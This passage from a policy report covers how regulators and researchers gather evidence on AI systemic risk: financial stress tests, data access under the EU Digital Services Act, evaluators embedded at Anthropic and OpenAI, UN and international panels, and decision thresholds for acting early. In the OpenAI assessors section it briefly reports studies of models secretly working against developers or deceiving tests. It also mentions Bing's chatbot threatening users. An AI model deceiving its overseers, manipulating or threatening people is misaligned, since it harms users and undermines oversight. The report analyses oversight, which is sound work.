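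The Bank was already running a system-wide test, only the second Britain has held. It covers private markets, such as lending by investment funds, and its scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a slowdown in AI development. The test therefore examines the effects of disappointing AI investments, not of AI malfunctions. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next system-wide test, but that the Bank had not decided.

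The Bank has firmer plans to prepare for cyberattacks. Its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep their services running will include threats from the most advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities would work together during several cyber incidents at once.

Simulations can explore behaviour that nobody has yet seen in a real market. In her April letter, Breeden wrote that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to find out when AI trading agents might all buy or sell together. To simulate this, researchers could fill an artificial market with agents, vary how many use the same model and see at what point a small fall in prices becomes a crash. They could then rerun the same crash with a pause in trading. The Bank also wants to explore whether giving the agents different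 goals would reduce the danger, but Breeden's letter gave no results.

A simulation's accuracy depends on how realistically its agents behave. If real traders switch off their AI tools in a panic and simulated traders cannot, the simulation will exaggerate the crash. The results could also change when companies release new AI models, so regulators would have to repeat the simulation. Experiments on groups of agents that solve programming problems have found large differences between models.

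### Which decisions each method can support

Jackson and colleagues point out that an estimate can be good enough for one purpose but not another. A regulator enforcing a limit on risk needs a cautious upper bound, while one choosing between two safety measures may only need to know which is better. The table ranks the methods by how costly a decision each could reasonably justify on its own.

| Rank | Method | Can help to decide | Cannot settle |
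|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stress tests and simulations | How much spare money or backup a system needs to survive a given shock | How likely the shock is |
| 2 | Risk models with probabilities | Which step towards a disaster to block first | Whether the total risk is below a limit |
| 3 | Incident databases | Which known failures to investigate and fix | Whether harm is rising |
| 4 | Expert surveys | Which measures to try first | How much a measure would help |
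| 5 | Pathways and frameworks without numbers | What to start measuring | Which risk deserves more money |

Stress tests come first because reserves and backups help against many shocks, including some unrelated to AI. A bank that can survive a day without its payment software is safer whether an AI-assisted attack or a faulty update causes the outage.

The payment example shows why risk models are better at comparing measures than at proving safety. Suppose each of the four probabilities could be three times too high or too low. If all four are wrong in the same direction, the true rate could be 81 times higher or lower than one outage in 50 years, which means anything from more than one a year to one in about 4,000 years. That range is too wide to be useful for enforcing a limit. But if the steps are independent, halving the probability of any one of them halves the total rate, whatever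 the other probabilities are. The regulator can therefore compare the cost of halving each one without knowing the true rate.

This ranking suits sudden failures better than slow ones. A gradual loss of skill or political influence has no single shock to simulate and few incidents to count. For slow failures, the best place to start may be a pathway described without numbers, because a government can use it to decide what to begin recording now.

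## Who has the data, and how independent are the researchers?

Records of slow change help researchers only if they can see them, and private companies hold most of the data on how people use AI. How much an outsider can find out depends on the question:

| Question | What a researcher needs | Who holds it | Usual terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a model do? | The model, ideally including unreleased versions | The developer | Anyone can test a released model, but the developer chooses who tests the others |
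| How does AI affect its users? | Usage data (records of how people use a product) | The company that runs the product | Mostly its own staff |
| How many organisations depend on one model? | Records of who uses which model, and for what | Developers, cloud companies and their customers | Confidential |
| How has society changed? | Statistics on jobs, health or voting | Governments | Totals are public, and approved researchers can often study individual records |

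Models are the easiest to study. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open model and examine it without asking permission, and OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Shared dependence, where many organizations rely on the same model, is the hardest to study because no public register shows which employers use which model to screen applicants.

Some of the best studies don't need an AI company's help. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, for example, used only a survey and national records, so no developer could have blocked it. But few countries have records as complete as Denmark's.

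### Degrees of independence

A fully independent researcher chooses what to investigate and does not depend on the company under study for pay, data or permission to publish. Most research on AI does not meet all of these conditions.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls the data | Who chooses the question | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company research on its own users | The company | The company | The company | The company decides |
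| University research on company data | Usually universities and research funders | The company | The researchers, as far as the data allow | Whatever the two sides agreed |
| Evaluators inside an AI company | Varies, and some take no payment from the company | The company | The two sides agree on a scope | The company can remove confidential material |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Developers, in the case of unreleased models | The institute, within government priorities | Confidentiality agreements |
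| Scientific panels | Mostly governments | Mostly the authors of published studies | The panel, within its mandate | The panel's own rules |
| Researchers who recruit their own participants | Research funders | The researchers | The researchers | None from the company |

The researchers with the most data tend to be the least independent. Anthropic's researchers could study real conversations with Claude, while Velez and colleagues had to build their own chatbot and recruit people to use it. Anthropic did publish an unwelcome trend in its results, so company research can be candid. But outsiders cannot rerun the study or see what the company chose not to study or publish.

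A developer that chooses which of its studies to publish can mislead readers even if every published study is sound. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness and its developer runs 20 small studies. By chance, about ten will find slightly less loneliness among users and ten slightly more. If the developer publishes only the studies that found less, anyone who reads them all will conclude that the chatbot helps.

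Former staff have accused OpenAI of something similar. In December 2025, Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left the company's economic research team, telling colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for OpenAI. Unnamed sources told Wired that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, and a spokesperson said the economic research team had widened its scope. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the unpublished work.

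### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies privately sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

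Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, desks and much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

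METR had already been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says METR held about fifteen interviews and spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. That is roughly half a year's work for one person. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

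METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate, although METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, a broader scope than the categories it described in October. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say how much was missing, so readers know they are relying on its judgement.

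METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners get their authority from the law, while METR has only what Anthropic agreed to.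 Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so an evaluator cannot simply check a company's figures against a standard, as an accountant would. Even a perfectly independent evaluator would not solve this, because scientists usually develop standards by criticising each other's evidence, which they cannot do if the evidence stays secret.

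### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come partly from the organisations' own statements, several of which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
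| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the conditions of the assessment. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessors' work, and must approve each person Transluce sends. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but is not allowed to publish any results about such models. Transluce will tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. An oversight committee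 of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI can also ask for a delay. When OpenAI published its principles for assessors in September, it wanted time to fix problems before they became public, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A short delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about, say, lonely users, which nobody could use in an attack.

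OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Nightingale's researchers also think the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

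Goodfire's position is the most awkward. Mowshowitz describes its work as much like a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A possible future sale gives Goodfire some reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

These agreements mainly concern models and what companies do with them. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. An assessor might therefore learn that a model tends to manipulate people in tests, but not how many customers it has manipulated or what happened to them. None of the announced studies would measure loneliness, lost skills or how many employers rely on the same model. This focus suits the capability view of systemic risk much better than the other three views.

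### Asking for data under the Digital Services Act

The EU has gone furthest in giving researchers a legal right to data about effects on society. Before the Digital Services Act, access depended on the platforms' goodwill, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. That goodwill proved unreliable when Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular research tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026).

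Article 40 of the Act offers two routes. Researchers who want data that is already public, such as posts anyone can read, apply directly to the platform. For internal data they must become "vetted researchers", which takes several steps:

1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is often Ireland.
2. The regulator in the platform's country checks that the research concerns systemic risk in the EU, that the applicant is independent of commercial interests and has disclosed the funding, and that the data will be safe.
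3. If satisfied, it sends the platform a formal request.
4. The platform can ask for changes if it does not have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets. It must then suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides.

The system opened in October 2025. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the first day for TikTok data to study how paid political content had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. About 80 working days later, they were refused because they had failed five of the seven conditions. Goanta and Iamnitchi describe the result in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026).

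All three worked at Dutch universities, but they had not proved their status, partly because they sent documents in a language that the Irish regulator could not use for a legal decision. They also had not sufficiently shown that they were independent of commercial interests, could keep the data secure and needed all the data they had requested. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation, because they had treated the request like a grant application when it was a legal procedure that needed lawyers and security staff. The case is therefore evidence of a demanding process rather than of obstruction by TikTok.

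Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained any data by then, as Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*. Even after approval, the Irish regulator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to Mondaq.

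Researchers and platforms may also disagree about what data researchers have a right to see. According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), the Act never defines "data", and platforms prefer to read it as totals and ready-made datasets. That reading would rule out much of the research on chatbots, because a table of how many messages people send each day cannot show whether the chatbot flattered them or talked them into something.

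Article 40 now covers ChatGPT, which the Commission designated in August as a search engine because the law has no category for AI services, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. OpenAI could argue that conversations unrelated to search, such as those with lonely users, fall outside the designation. These rules do not apply to chatbots below the Act's size threshold. Article 40 also gives researchers no obvious way to find out which banks or employers have built a model into their own software, because those businesses are not platforms. It could therefore do very little for research on monoculture, though it could help research on users a good deal.

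### Reasons to withhold data, and some ways round them

Companies have good reasons not to give their data to everyone who asks. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and plans to resign. A message that mentions a rare disease, a village and a job may identify the person who wrote it, even with the name removed. Companies also hold some technical information that could help attackers, and details of how they train their models that could help competitors.

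Privacy is the easiest of these problems to solve. Researchers can work on a secure computer that lets them analyse records but not copy them, while staff check every result before releasing it. Statistical offices have done this for years with tax and health records. Researchers can also write a program and test it on invented conversations. The company then runs it on the real ones and returns only the totals. Under the procedure published on EUR-Lex, platforms can suggest how to provide access, but the regulator doesn't have to agree.

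Totals can still reveal information about individuals, for instance if a town has only one user of a certain age. Differential privacy addresses this by adding a random number to each total. Suppose this typically shifts a total by about two, up or down. The error would hardly matter if 500 out of 10,000 users showed signs of dependence on a chatbot. But if the reported total for a village was three, a researcher could not tell whether the true number was one or five, which protects the villagers' privacy.

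This protection weakens as researchers ask more questions. If they could ask for the same total 100 times, with a new random number added each time, the average would be very close to the true figure. The company must therefore either limit the number of questions or add larger errors. This hinders studies of cumulative effects most, because researchers ask about the same people month after month.

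None of these methods protects a trade secret, because the result itself may be the secret. The amount of computing power behind a new model, for example, is commercially sensitive even if an evaluator handles it securely. But research on society seldom needs such information. A researcher can study whether heavy users grow lonelier without knowing how the company trained the model. So trade secrets are a much better reason for redacting METR's report than for refusing access to usage data.

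### Legal risks for uninvited researchers

A company may close the accounts of researchers who test its models without an invitation, or threaten to sue them, because good research often looks like misuse. Someone checking whether a chatbot will help a stalker, for example, has to ask as a stalker would. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and would let an independent body review account closures.

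In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people doing good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy helps researchers who look for ways to break into a system, but it is less clear whether it helps those who test whether a chatbot treats women worse than men. It also doesn't stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

### Public money for research on systemic risk

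Britain has tried paying independent researchers directly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 projects that won Systemic AI Safety Grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. More than 300 teams applied. Outside reviewers narrowed these to 82, an expert panel assessed them, and the institute made the final choice. Government funding reduces the winners' dependence on AI companies, but the government has its own interests because it hopes to attract AI investment.

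Several projects directly address the disputed questions. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is working out how to investigate systemic incidents and learn from them. The Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-generated disinformation could worsen unrest after an attack, a scenario similar to Kasirzadeh's but on a smaller scale. Three teams are examining how AI agents cooperate or compete, and other work examines how automation affects operators' skills. No project title mentions following chatbot users for years or counting how many employers share a model, perhaps because £200,000 would not pay for either.

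The institute expected findings within twelve months. Its announcement shows what the government chose to fund and describes the teams' plans, but it contains no results.

### Where the evidence comes from

The organisations in the British programme are all in the UK, except for two in Canada and one in Australia. The rest of the evidence also comes mostly from a few Western countries. The main trials on persuasion and companionship recruited American or British adults, and the best employment records are American and Danish. The tutoring experiment in Türkiye is a rare exception. Article 40 covers only risks within the EU, and Boutopoulou wants better access for researchers in Britain, which already has far more researchers than most countries.

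Results from rich countries may not apply elsewhere. In many poorer countries most people work informally, so a payroll study like the American one would miss them. A chatbot that gives mediocre medical advice might harm people who could have seen a doctor but help those who couldn't. Models also tend to work less well in languages with little training data.

Averages can hide that last problem. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations in English and 4% in another language, and 95% of the conversations that researchers examine are in English. They would report an overall rate of 1.15%. A health ministry that relied on this figure in a country where everybody speaks the other language would underestimate its own problem by more than two thirds. Companies could help by publishing their results for each language and country, which they could do without revealing trade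 secrets or sharing any conversations.

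## How much evidence is enough to act?

A health ministry that had accurate figures for its own language would still have to decide whether they justified a new rule. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

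In July, the United Nations scientific panel on AI gave a more one-sided version of the dilemma, saying that by the time governments have the evidence for a decision, it may be too late to make it. The panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and listed three remedies: more realistic tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and tracking how systems behave after release, which is the only one of the three that could show what AI does to a society.

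### Who writes the international reports

Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit in Britain. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, leads more than 30 writers, who have full discretion over the content. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India and the EU, nominate advisers, who give only technical feedback. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, is not on the published list of nominating countries.

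The writers disagree about a lot. Kasirzadeh, for example, fears that small harms will add up to a collapse, while Kapoor expects societies to adapt. They consider reviewers' comments and make changes "where appropriate", and the report carries a disclaimer that no individual necessarily agrees with the result. Readers therefore cannot easily tell who disagreed about what. The 2026 edition also covers less than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models, leaves out bias and environmental damage, and has only two chapters on systemic risks, one about jobs and one about human autonomy.

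The UN panel has a more formal basis. The General Assembly created it in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN press release. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it.

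Neither body recommends policies. The UN panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement, but its first report describes a "broad consensus" and says no member has to endorse every point. Britain had urged the panel to publish rules for handling differences of opinion.

The panel's treatment of jobs shows why such rules matter. The panel takes the difference between the American and Danish employment studies as evidence that AI's effects vary with institutional setting, but much of that difference comes from the studies' choice of comparison groups. The panel had about three months between its first meeting and publication, which left little time to debate such points.

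Climate scientists have a more developed procedure, which Bommasani (2025) presented as a model in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), authors discuss a question until they agree rather than voting on it. If they can't agree, they use standard terms tied to probabilities ("likely" means at least 66%), describe the alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments. Bommasani argued that the International AI Safety Report gathered evidence well but was not designed to form a consensus, and proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, do this. He conceded that the conference depends heavily on industry money, but thought its conflict-of-interest rules could deal with this.

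The two international reports agree on a great deal, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel that produced the second. At least two other members of the panel advised on the first report, and the panel cites that report as evidence.

### What governments did in Geneva

The UN panel presented its findings on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The EU stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio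 and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

The meeting mainly produced a summary of where views converged, such as on protecting children and helping poorer countries develop and govern AI. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' choice makes sense, because a country gains little from being told that a frontier model's risks are uncertain if nobody there can assess the model.

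UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the panel launched its report, according to UN News' *‘The science is here’*. But the Dialogue next meets in May 2027 in New York and has no mandate to meet after that.

### Can a demand for evidence be a way to delay?

Researchers have argued more openly than either panel about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a criminal can find a chatbot's instructions with a search engine, an expensive rule for chatbots will prevent little crime.

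Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that waiting for evidence draws attention to the risks that are easiest to detect. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot insults a particular group, but subtler bias is harder to detect, and effects on a whole society are harder still. A long run without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions encouraged engineers to neglect warnings before it broke apart on its tenth.

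Companies also control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a worried engineer's email may later be used as evidence in court. If no law requires companies to record problems, a government that waits for more evidence may not find any.

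Casper and colleagues compare some calls for evidence with the campaigns of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which stressed scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI or technology businesses that the article did not disclose. This is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Some of the authors have since disclosed their ties, including those to World Labs and Databricks.

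The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of rule. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing evidence.

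Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025 and the United States one. Bommasani and colleagues have also come to support outside testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring of harm after release and legal protection for independent researchers. They prefer to encourage testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. The two groups also still differ over how much proof a government needs before it restricts a model.

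Casper and colleagues take the burden of oversight a little too lightly. They rightly call the downside of registration "practically negligible", but an outside assessment such as METR's at Anthropic takes much more work.

The shared agenda also concentrates on the companies that build advanced models. But a regulator would need disclosure from a country's banks to discover that most of them rely on the same model.

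### When is it cheaper to wait?

Suppose a government can spend 10 now to prevent a possible loss of 100, or wait a year for research to show whether the risk is real. If it waits and the risk is real, society loses 40 during that year, and the government then spends 10 to prevent the other 60. If the risk isn't real, society loses nothing and the government spends nothing.

Acting now always means a loss of 10. Waiting means a loss of 50 if the risk is real and no loss if it isn't. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 5 if the risk has a 10% chance of being real, and 25 if it has a 50% chance. The two options have the same expected loss at 20%, and waiting has the lower expected loss only below that.

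Now suppose that society loses only 5 during the year. Waiting then costs 15 if the risk is real, and it is the cheaper choice up to a probability of about 67%. The general rule is:

threshold = cost of acting ÷ (cost of acting + loss during the delay)

The total loss of 100 doesn't appear in the formula. As long as the remaining loss is worth preventing, the decision depends on how much of the loss becomes irreversible while the government waits. It may therefore be justified to wait on a huge danger that is a year away but act immediately on a smaller one that would do most of its damage straight away.

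The example assumes that research will settle the question and that the government loses nothing more if acting turns out to be a mistake. The table shows the threshold without these assumptions.

| Assumption | Waiting is cheaper if the probability is below |
|---|---|
| The delay loses 40 | 20% |
| The delay loses 5 | 67% |
| The delay loses 40, and research has only an even chance of giving an answer | 13% |
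| The delay loses 40, and the government recovers 8 of the 10 if the risk is not real | 5% |
| The delay loses 40, and a mistaken rule does a further 30 of lasting damage | 50% |

The last two rows help explain why reasonable people disagree about acting early. Even if they agree completely about AI, they may differ on how quickly governments repeal bad rules. Someone who expects prompt repeal will want to act on a 10% risk, while someone who expects bad rules to last will want to wait even at 40%.

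The third row shows why waiting without collecting evidence is a poor choice. At a probability of 15%, waiting has an expected cost of 7.5 if research will give a clear answer. If it won't, the government should act now and spend 10. The research is therefore worth up to 2.5, a quarter of the cost of acting.

Cumulative harms can make it easy to wait too long. If society loses 5 units a year, waiting one more year for better evidence will often look sensible. But if the research stays inconclusive and the government keeps waiting, society will have lost 40 units after eight years. This is a realistic worry, because four years of employment data have not settled how many jobs AI has eliminated. A government could guard against it by deciding at the start how long it will wait.

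Nobody knows these probabilities and losses to within a few percentage points, so the calculation is more useful for finding out which number a disagreement depends on than for giving a precise answer. If two ministers both put the risk at about 30% but disagree about whether to act, they should discuss how much damage a year's delay would do.

### How a finding reaches someone who can act

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The panel must describe the facts and give its reasons, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone has suffered harm. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, but the Act does not oblige it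 to do either.

An alert must also identify the developer concerned. This works well if one model has learned to break into power stations, but badly if ten ordinary models from ten companies all reject the same job applicants.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can warn about a danger to the EU's financial system without naming a company. On 7 July, it published its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), dated 25 June. According to its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the Board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

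The ESRB relied on evidence about what models can do and how banks defend themselves. Software makers usually have 90 days to fix a newly found flaw before it becomes public. Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack. The most advanced models are much faster and likely to find many more flaws. Banks test each fix before installing it, because a faulty one can cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. If a bank can test ten urgent fixes a week and 40 arrive, it must leave 30 flaws open or install 30 untested fixes.

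This is a convincing account of how the harm could happen, but the warning includes no estimate of how likely a crisis is. The ESRB also expects AI to strengthen banks' defences over the next few years, but it acted because it thinks attackers will benefit sooner.

The warning is "of a general nature", so no particular authority had to reply. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets nevertheless endorsed it on the day it appeared. They followed with a joint statement on 31 July, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026). The European Central Bank also told the largest banks to prepare an action plan by 31 October. This should not count as a result of the warning, because the warning cites it as an example of what authorities were already doing. The ESRB plans to reassess the danger every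 quarter.

Finance had the advantage of an institution responsible for looking at the whole system, supervisors with legal powers over banks, and an existing EU law on digital resilience. A researcher who found that doctors across Europe were losing the ability to work without AI would have no equivalent institution to tell.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Governments can also decide beforehand which finding will lead to which action. In the United States, for example, unemployment benefits last longer in a state once unemployment there passes levels set in law. People who disagree about whether a problem will occur can still agree on what to do if it does, and they don't have to negotiate during a crisis.

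AI companies already use triggers of this kind. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several developers added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Each company had to respond to its own test results, and did so by restricting its product. The rule put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe, so nobody had to show that one had helped anyone make a weapon.

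Companies both define these triggers and judge whether a model has reached them, which weakens the triggers. The UN panel notes that nobody outside the companies verifies the thresholds. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed one.

A government could set triggers for slow harms too. Suppose it tests a sample of doctors every year without AI, and agrees to require regular practice without AI if scores fall below a certain level. Suppose also that each year's test has a 5% chance of a low result even if skills have not changed, and that errors in different years are independent. If one low result is enough to act, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 years is 64%. If the government waits for two low results in a row, the chance falls to about 4%.

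The second rule takes at least a year longer to detect a real decline. Regular practice is a small burden and probably useful anyway, so a false alarm does little harm and one low result should be enough to act. If the agreed response were to ban AI from hospitals, waiting for two low results would be more sensible.

A trigger can also fail if hospitals train doctors for the test, or if AI damages a skill that the test doesn't cover. If skill becomes much harder to restore below a certain point, the trigger has to be set well above that point.

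### Matching the measure to the evidence

A government rarely has to choose between doing nothing and banning a product. Cheaper and more easily reversible measures need less evidence:

| Measure | Evidence that could justify it | Cost if the risk is not real | Cost of holding back if it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as recording which models banks use | A plausible way for the harm to happen | Staff time and some loss of privacy | No baseline against which to measure later damage |
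| Disclosure and incident reporting | Signs that companies know more than the public does | Paperwork and some risk to trade secrets | Only companies see the early warnings |
| Backups, reserves and practice without AI | Tests in which systems fail together or people lose skills | Money and time, though these also help with other shocks | Slower recovery, or none |
| Conditions on use, such as human review | Measured harm in a real setting, or tests that cannot rule out severe harm | Slower and more expensive services | More people suffer avoidable harm |
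| Limits on deployment | Good evidence that AI causes serious harm, or a credible route to harm that nobody could undo | People lose a useful product | Possibly permanent damage |

Under the last row, a government may restrict a product before anyone has suffered harm, but only if the damage would be irreversible and a cheaper measure would not prevent it. Without both conditions, almost any frightening scenario could justify a ban. People who view AI as a normal technology would object that governments are bad at judging which scenarios are credible. Publishing an explanation of each step towards the harm would at least let outsiders find the weak steps.

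Measures that impose little burden still have to produce something useful. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing and gives the government's main standards agency only a consultative role. Such access is easy to provide, but the government will learn little from it unless somebody uses the time to examine the model.

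A government that has to restrict a product on weak evidence can limit the damage from a mistake by giving the rule an expiry date. The restriction might end after two years, for example, unless the regulator showed that it was still necessary. But a company that disliked the rule would then have a reason to withhold its data until the rule expired, so the same law would have to require disclosure.
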